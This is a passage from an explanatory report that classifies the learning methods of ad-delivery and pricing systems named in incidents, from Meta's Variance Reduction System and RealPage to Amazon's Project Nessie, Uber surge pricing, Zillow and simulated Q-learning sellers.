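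The problem arose after targeting, so removing targeting options could not solve it. The settlement therefore required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes as a way to make the audience that sees a housing ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, and an outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance. A U.S. government letter to the court gave 27 June 2026 as the agreement's end date.

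### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta defines *variance* as the share of an ad's impressions that would have to move between groups for their split to match that of the eligible audience. If that audience is half women and half men but 62 per cent of the impressions go to men, the variance is 12 per cent. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

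The VRS acts just before the auction:

1. It checks which groups have so far received too few impressions of a housing ad and which have received too many.
2. It looks up the viewer's profile, a list of numbers from a model trained on ad clicks. Meta excludes direct information about sex and race from that model's inputs.
3. One learned controller for sex and another for estimated race each vote to raise the ad's bid or leave it alone. A hand-written rule combines the votes, and a tie means no change.
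4. If the vote is to raise the bid, the VRS multiplies the advertiser bid by a fixed number, and the auction continues as usual.

In the earlier auction, the flat would need a multiplier of (2.5 − 0.5)/1.0 = 2 to tie with the watch for the second viewer. Meta's engineers chose a single multiplier that would have ranked a housing ad first in about 40 per cent of past cases, rather than calculating one for each auction. They also tested a version that lowered the bid whenever the controllers voted for no change.

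#### Learning from batches

The reward is the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones. For privacy, the controller receives only the total for a batch of impressions, so it has to work out how much each impression contributed.

Suppose women are underserved and viewers have only two kinds of profile, X and Y. A batch with three X viewers and one Y viewer earns +2, and a batch with one X and three Y earns −2. If viewers with the same profile contribute equally, each X must contribute +1 and each Y −1, so the controller learns to raise the bid for X and leave it unchanged for Y. In effect, it learns to infer from profiles which viewers are probably in the underserved group, although nobody tells it which ones are.

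#### Is it reinforcement learning?

Timmaraju and colleagues call the VRS a reinforcement learning system and define a Markov decision process with γ = 1. But they also write that the agent's actions "do not influence the transitions into future states", compare the task to a contextual bandit, and conclude that methods such as Q-learning and REINFORCE are "unnecessarily complex" for it.

Meta's training method supports the comparison. The reward arrives late only because Meta groups impressions into batches. Training then divides the batch total so that each adjustment gets credit for its own impression and not for later ones. The discount factor (γ) of 1 just means that the rewards in a batch are added at full weight. Pinterest's system has γ = 0 and Meta's has γ = 1, yet both learn one-step values, so an investigator can't classify a system by its discount factor alone.

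The claim about future states is true only within a batch. By the time Meta updates the counts, earlier adjustments have changed the variance, as they are meant to, and the variance is part of the controller's next input. The VRS therefore affects its later states, but it doesn't predict that effect and isn't credited for it in training. As a whole, it works much like a pacer, comparing an actual figure with a target and acting to reduce the difference. The learned part identifies which viewers would help reduce it.

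The best label for Meta's system is a contextual bandit trained offline. Its training data came from a simulator that chose actions uniformly at random, and the policy stays fixed after training. Meta can call this reinforcement learning only in the broad sense of the term.

The system that the government blamed was thus probably a supervised model within an auction, and what Meta called reinforcement learning was the remedy. Filing the housing case in a database under "reinforcement learning" because of Meta's paper would classify it by the remedy instead of the system blamed.

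#### What the remedy achieved

Meta ran a two-week A/B test and counted the housing ads with variance above 10 per cent. The table shows how much their share fell.

| Version | Variance by sex | Variance by estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% fewer ads above the limit | 30% fewer |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% fewer | 54% fewer |

These improvements are large, but the figures come from Meta and cover only ads with at least 300 impressions. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports outside experiments with real ads that confirmed the fall in variance but also showed that advertisers paid more per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people.

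The same evaluation criticises the settlement for counting impressions instead of individuals, and the VRS's reward has the same weakness. Showing an ad once to each of 100 women gives the same reward as showing it five times to each of 20. The evaluation also objects that the settlement lets Meta reduce the disparity by showing opportunities to fewer people in the better-served group, and lets it apply the system only to small advertisers. The remedy is to change what Meta counts and which ads the system covers. The evaluation reports that its alternative reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers.

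### Verdicts

The automatic bidder is the hardest part of Facebook's 2019 system to classify. Ali and colleagues explain that Facebook could place bids for advertisers who had set only a budget, but they don't explain how it chose those bids. Zhou and colleagues cite a bidder at Meta that used offline reinforcement learning to tune an existing policy, but that bidder isn't evidence about the software that delivered the ads in the 2019 study.

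| Part | Case or period | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, prediction model | Skewed job and housing ads, 2019 | Supervised ranking | Inferred from the experiments and the government's allegation; exploration unknown |
| Facebook, auction rule | The same ads | Rule-based system | Documented for 2023, inferred for 2019 |
| Facebook, pacer and automatic bidder | The same ads | None | Not established |
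| Meta, Variance Reduction System | Housing ads, 2023 | Contextual bandit trained offline, with hand-written rules | Documented |
| PID pacers at LinkedIn, Yahoo and Alibaba | No reported harm | Rule-based system | Documented in general, not for a particular date |
| Pinterest, learned layer over its pacer | No reported harm, 2026 | Contextual bandit | Documented |
| Alibaba, AIGB-Pearl | No reported harm, 2025 | Full reinforcement learning | Documented for live tests; wider use not established |

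## Pricing engines named in incident reports

A pricing engine is software that sets or recommends prices. Its results depend on what other sellers do, and those sellers often use pricing software too. Two such programs can together produce strange prices even if neither learns.

### The $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011 the biologist Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, traced how two Amazon sellers priced new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

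0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.26843,

a rise of about 26.8 per cent.

Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives both sellers' prices from when Eisen's laboratory first noticed them, so readers can check the explanation.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook | bordeebook's recorded price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seen | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 | "nearly $2.8 million" |
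| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

Applying the two multipliers for ten rounds gives a price only $41 above the recorded peak. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. UPI (2011) reports that Eisen guessed an Amazon employee had stepped in. Starting from the 19 April prices, the same rules would have taken 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to pass the old peak.

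Each rule made some sense on its own. Eisen assumes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He suspects that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one from another seller if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Prices spiralled upwards because the product of the two multipliers was above 1 and neither seller had set an upper limit. If each had priced 1 per cent below the other, each round would have cut their prices by about 2 per cent.

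Each seller's system affected the prices it later responded to, because the other seller's rule took each new price as input. But the multipliers stayed the same throughout, even though no sensible objective would have rewarded a price of $23 million, so these were two rule-based systems in a feedback loop.

### RealPage's rent recommendations

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software helped competing landlords raise rents together. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months.

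The settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 sets separate rules for two ways RealPage's software uses landlords' private data. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data in "runtime operation", when the software calculates a rent. It could still train its models on private data, but only if the data were at least 12 months old. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) describes these models as "predictive".

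A model that has stopped learning can still follow a competitor's rent. Suppose a model predicts the chance of letting a flat at each of three rents, and a rule picks the rent with the highest expected income.

| Monthly rent | Chance of letting, rivals at $1,000 | Expected income | Chance of letting, rivals at $1,200 | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | $900 | 92% | $920 |
| $1,100 | 85% | $935 | 90% | $990 |
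| $1,200 | 75% | $900 | 85% | $1,020 |

When the rivals raise their rents, the recommendation rises from $1,100 to $1,200, although the model's parameters haven't changed. This is the pricing equivalent of supervised ranking, with possible rents instead of videos. The runtime limit would stop the model from using competitors' private rents when it makes a recommendation, and the training limit would prevent it from being trained on active leases.

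Some of the alleged harm came from rules rather than predictions. The Justice Department says the software had features that limited rent decreases and aligned prices between competitors. Under the settlement, RealPage would have to remove or redesign them. Another feature accepted recommended rents automatically. Landlords would have to switch it on themselves, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*. RealPage didn't admit wrongdoing.

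Private lease data from RealPage's customers would include leases signed at rents the software had recommended, so its models probably learned partly from the results of earlier recommendations. That makes a retraining loop likely, but it doesn't show that the software tried different rents on purpose or credited the rent set in one month with income earned later. The settlement announcement doesn't give the training target, the retraining schedule or any information about exploration. "Supervised prediction with a pricing rule" is the best label, but it is an inference. The settlement may also restrict what RealPage can build next, because a bandit that updated every night on new private leases would be hard to reconcile with the 12-month limit.

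### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023. In a less redacted complaint that November, the FTC (2023) alleged that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie had pushed other online shops into raising their prices.

In experiments in the early 2010s, Amazon found that many competitors matched its prices even when it raised them. According to the FTC, Nessie predicted how likely the lowest-priced shop for a product was to follow an increase. Amazon then raised prices where competitors seemed most likely to follow, and kept the higher price if they did. The FTC says the company considered the risk worthwhile if other shops followed at least 20 per cent of the time.

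A 20 per cent threshold makes sense if a successful price increase earns at least four times what a failed one costs. Suppose Amazon gains $400 when a competitor follows, and loses $100 in sales when the competitor doesn't and Amazon has to reverse the increase. At a 20 per cent success rate, the expected gain is 0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 100 = 0.

The FTC cites Amazon's estimate that Nessie added $334 million to its profits in 2018 and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018, Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items that customers bought. Amazon switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, often pausing it for the holiday season and Prime Day sale, when the media and customers were paying more attention.

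Nessie's results on the control test are unusual. It affected the conditions Amazon later faced, because competitors changed their prices in response, and it predicted how a competitor would respond to a particular action by Amazon. Few of the feed rankers in incident reports are known to predict their own effects like this. But the FTC's account doesn't show that any model was trained on the profits that followed. People at Amazon noticed that competitors copied its price increases, decided that a temporary loss of sales was worth it, and chose when to run the tool. They could have supplied all the foresight, as Pinterest's engineers did for its ad campaigns.

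The section of the complaint about Nessie doesn't name a learning method or say whether the results of each price increase went back into the training data. It also doesn't say whether the 20 per cent figure was a threshold for each product or a test of the whole project. Nessie is most likely supervised prediction with a pricing rule, but the prediction could have come from something as simple as a table of how often each competitor had followed earlier increases.

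Amazon disputes the account. A spokesman told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" an old algorithm, which he said was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. Two later rulings concern the law rather than how the software worked. A judge allowed the federal claims to proceed in October 2024, according to BCLP's *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts* (2024). In March 2025, the court dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's state-law claims about the project, according to Law360.

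### Uber's surge pricing in emergencies

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. Uber was charging people leaving the area up to four times its normal fares, with a minimum of A$100. Uber explained that prices rise automatically when demand does, then offered free rides and refunds.

Prices can rise "automatically" without any learning. Suppose a fare multiplier equals the number of ride requests in an area divided by the number of free cars, with a minimum of 1. On an ordinary afternoon with 50 requests and 50 cars, the multiplier is 1. If an emergency brings 200 requests for the same 50 cars, it rises to 4 at the next update. The formula has no input that distinguishes a siege from the end of a concert.

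The closest technical evidence is an outside audit, *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), for which Chen, Mislove and Wilson ran 43 simulated copies of the passenger app in San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks. They found that Uber divided each city into areas with separate price multipliers and updated the multipliers every five minutes. Multipliers tended to be higher when there were fewer spare cars and longer waits. A formula that responds to current supply and demand could produce this pattern, but so could a learned model with the same inputs.

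Calling Uber's 2014 pricing engine a "rule-based system" is an inference, because outsiders don't have the formula and don't know whether it used demand forecasts or how Uber's staff chose its settings. Uber has since changed how it calculates fares and now quotes a price before each trip, so classifying its current system requires separate evidence. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, uses reinforcement learning to estimate a driver's future income from each location, as Rawat describes, but it uses those estimates to match drivers with passengers, not to set fares.

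In July 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to limit its prices during emergencies to the normal range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days. If the four highest daily multipliers were 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.8, the cap would be 2.8. Such a cap works equally well whether a formula, a bandit or a full reinforcement learner sets the prices.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

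Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes from their owners in 2018 to resell within months. In November 2021 it closed the business, wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter and said it would cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The AI Incident Database lists the closure as an incident involving a predictive pricing tool.

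The models predicted what homes were worth and what they would sell for some months later. The sale price is only a delayed label for a single house, so a six-month forecast isn't evidence of reinforcement learning.

Even a model with no average error can lose money in this business, because owners choose whether to accept. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 100 homes worth $300,000 each. Half the offers are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low. If owners accept 80 per cent of the high offers and 20 per cent of the low ones, Zillow buys 40 homes for too much and 10 for too little. It overpays by an average of

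(40 × $15,000 − 10 × $15,000) / 50 = $9,000.

Renovation and selling costs are extra. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and an engineer who tested the model on all 100 homes would miss it.

People also helped set the price by deciding how much profit to aim for and how many homes to buy. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that the company had raised offers above its models' figures to buy more homes. If so, some of the losses came from a decision by managers, and a more accurate model wouldn't have prevented those losses.

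Zillow has not said publicly how its models and staff adjustments produced a final offer, or whether it used the results of earlier offers to choose later ones. The evidence supports the inference that Zillow used supervised prediction with staff adjustments. Nothing in the public record suggests full reinforcement learning.

### Simulated sellers that learn to keep prices high

None of these cases shows software learning to collude on prices. The usual evidence that it could is a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In its basic version, two sellers that can't communicate repeatedly set prices for similar products, each using Q-learning, a bootstrapping method.

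| Element | In the basic simulation |
|---|---|
| State | The prices both sellers charged in the previous period |
| Action | One of 15 prices |
| Reward | The seller's own profit in that period |
| Discount factor | 0.95 |

Two sellers with 15 possible prices each produce 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each seller learns 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates of the return, one for each price in each state. This is full reinforcement learning by every test, since a price changes the next state and its estimated return includes later profits.

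Calvano and colleagues measure the result by

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under ordinary competition, and a gain of 1 means they earn as much as if they had agreed to maximise their joint profit. In the basic market, these profits are about 0.223 and 0.337 per seller per period. The learners typically achieved a gain of 70 to 90 per cent, or a profit of about 0.30 to 0.33. The gain was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

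High prices alone don't prove collusion, so the researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, a punishment the sellers had learned, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices.

Punishment deters a seller from undercutting only if the seller takes future losses into account. Suppose each seller earns 3 per period at the high price. A seller that undercuts earns 5 immediately, but both sellers then earn 1 in each of the next two periods before prices recover. With a discount factor of γ, undercutting is worth 5 + γ + γ² over the three periods, and keeping the high price is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ². Undercutting is more profitable if γ + γ² is less than 1, which means γ is below about 0.62. A contextual bandit would undercut because it considers only the immediate reward.

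When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35 in their simulation, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. When they lowered it further, the gain rose slightly, which they attribute to the discount factor's effect on how fast the algorithm learns.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

The learners in the basic simulation needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle. If sellers changed their prices every hour, that would take 97 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that a newer method could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or less than six years at the same pace. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the learned punishments made undercutting for one period unprofitable. In the others, the gain from undercutting was typically a few hundredths of a per cent.

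Frick's learners maximise their average profit per period, so they credit prices with later profits without using a discount factor.

A company could shorten the wait by training its software in a simulated market first, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which collusion broke down when the trained policies were used in a different market. The review also cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough didn't collude, and finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

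High prices also don't require full reinforcement learning. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) simulated two sellers that used a bandit algorithm and ignored each other. When random variation in demand was small, the sellers' price experiments tended to move together. Each therefore underestimated how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone, and both charged more than competitive prices, though neither punished the other. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every price above the competitive level as collusion, although it uses "algorithmic collusion" that broadly itself. When the phrase appears, it helps to check whether the researchers tested for punishment or only measured prices.

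### Higher margins at German fuel stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence from a real market. It covers German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German law requires stations to report every price change but not what software they use, so the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it.

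The study classified a station as an adopter of the software if several measures of its pricing changed suddenly at about the same time. These measures included how often the station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a competitor. Most of the changes occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

Stations might also have adopted the software because they expected competition to change, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the rest of a station's brand as an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects whether the station adopts but shouldn't otherwise affect its margin. A brand's headquarters often makes such decisions for reasons unrelated to one station's local market.

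An earlier version of the study, from 2020, found that margins rose by about 9 per cent at stations with local competitors and did not rise at stations without them. In markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both adopted, by an estimated 28 per cent in the 2020 version. Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped local monopolies and single adopters.

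In markets where every station adopted, margins began to rise only after about a year. The researchers took this as a sign that the algorithms had gradually learned not to undercut each other. But the delay could also have other causes, such as staff adjusting the settings or the supplier updating the software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition".

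Fixed rules could have had a similar effect. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that a seller whose software responds quickly to a competitor's price can keep prices above the competitive level, even if the software doesn't learn and the sellers have no agreement. The slower competitor knows that any cut will be matched, so it has less reason to make one. Nobody outside the companies observed the German algorithms, so even strong evidence about margins does not establish their learning method.

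### Documented reinforcement learning for prices

Reinforcement learning has set real prices elsewhere. Rawat describes field experiments on Alibaba's shopping site Tmall that began in July 2018 and covered thousands of products. The software chose a price for each product once a day, using data on its price, sales, visitors and competition. One version used deep Q-learning to choose among price ranges, and another chose an exact price. Both used a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to an effective planning horizon of about 100 days.

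Alibaba's researchers first trained the pricing software on prices set by specialists and existing rules, to avoid losing money while it learned. They couldn't legally show customers different prices for the same product at the same time, so they compared products priced by the software with similar ones priced by people.

| Experiment | Measure | Learned prices | Prices set by people |
|---|---|---|---|
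| Clearance of 500 luxury items | Revenue per visitor, rescaled | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| The same clearance | Profit per visitor, rescaled | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Everyday goods, exact prices | Index of yearly growth in revenue per visitor | 6.07 | 1.00 |
| Everyday goods, price ranges | The same index | 5.03 | 1.00 |

The system uses full reinforcement learning, but Rawat reports no comparison with the same learner at γ = 0. The experiments also provide no evidence of collusion. The reward divides revenue by the number of visitors, so the software gets no direct credit if a low price today attracts more visitors tomorrow.

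In a 2015 pilot at five Hanting hotels in Shanghai, the learning software only recommended an average discount of 10, 20 or 30 per cent at each of ten stages before a night's stay. Its state was the current stage and the revenue per room so far. It learned from the total payments that followed, counting later payments as much as earlier ones, and explored about 10 per cent of the time. A conventional optimiser then decided how many rooms to offer through each sales channel.

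A room sold cheaply in advance isn't available to a guest who would pay more on the day, so the hotel has good reason to consider future demand when it sets prices. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 per cent compared with weighted combinations of other Shanghai hotels, and the chain adopted the system after the pilot. The system counts as full reinforcement learning for the same reasons as YouTube's Learned Ranking Function.

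### What the law calls a pricing algorithm

Recent laws define pricing algorithms by what they do or what data they use, and rarely by how they learn. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an unlawful agreement or coercing others to accept its recommendations.

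This definition covers both spreadsheet formulas and Q-learners. RealPage's software, as the government described it, would fit. The two booksellers' rules would fit only if both sellers had used the same tool, because a rule that one seller uses alone isn't "common". Nessie relied on competitors' prices, but it seems to fall outside the definition for the same reason.

New York passed two laws in 2025. One requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and defines an algorithm as a computational process that follows a set of rules. The other restricts software that coordinates rents between landlords. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels hadn't broken antitrust law merely by buying the same pricing software independently. On appeal, the hotels' customers no longer claimed that the software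 pooled confidential data.

A court can therefore find that a company used an unlawful pricing algorithm without deciding whether it learned.

### Verdicts

| System | Case or period | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Amazon booksellers | Price spiral, April 2011 | Rule-based systems | Inferred from prices that match the rules almost exactly |
| RealPage, rent recommendations | Alleged coordination, before the 2025 settlement | Supervised prediction with a pricing rule | Inferred from the settlement; exploration unknown |
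| Amazon, Project Nessie | Alleged price increases, 2014 to 2019 | Supervised prediction with a pricing rule | Inferred from a disputed complaint |
| Uber, surge multiplier | Sydney siege, 2014 | Rule-based system | Inferred from a later outside audit |
| Uber, current fares | 2026 | None | Not established |
| Zillow, offers for homes | Losses in 2021 | Supervised prediction with adjustments by staff | Inferred from company statements and a lawsuit |
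| Calvano and colleagues' sellers | Simulation, 2020 | Full reinforcement learning | Documented, but not a deployed system |
| German fuel-pricing software | Higher margins after 2017 | None | Not established |
| Alibaba, Tmall prices | No reported harm, from 2018 | Full reinforcement learning | Documented for field experiments |
| Hanting hotels, average discount | No reported harm, 2015 | Full reinforcement learning, with a conventional optimiser | Documented for the pilot |
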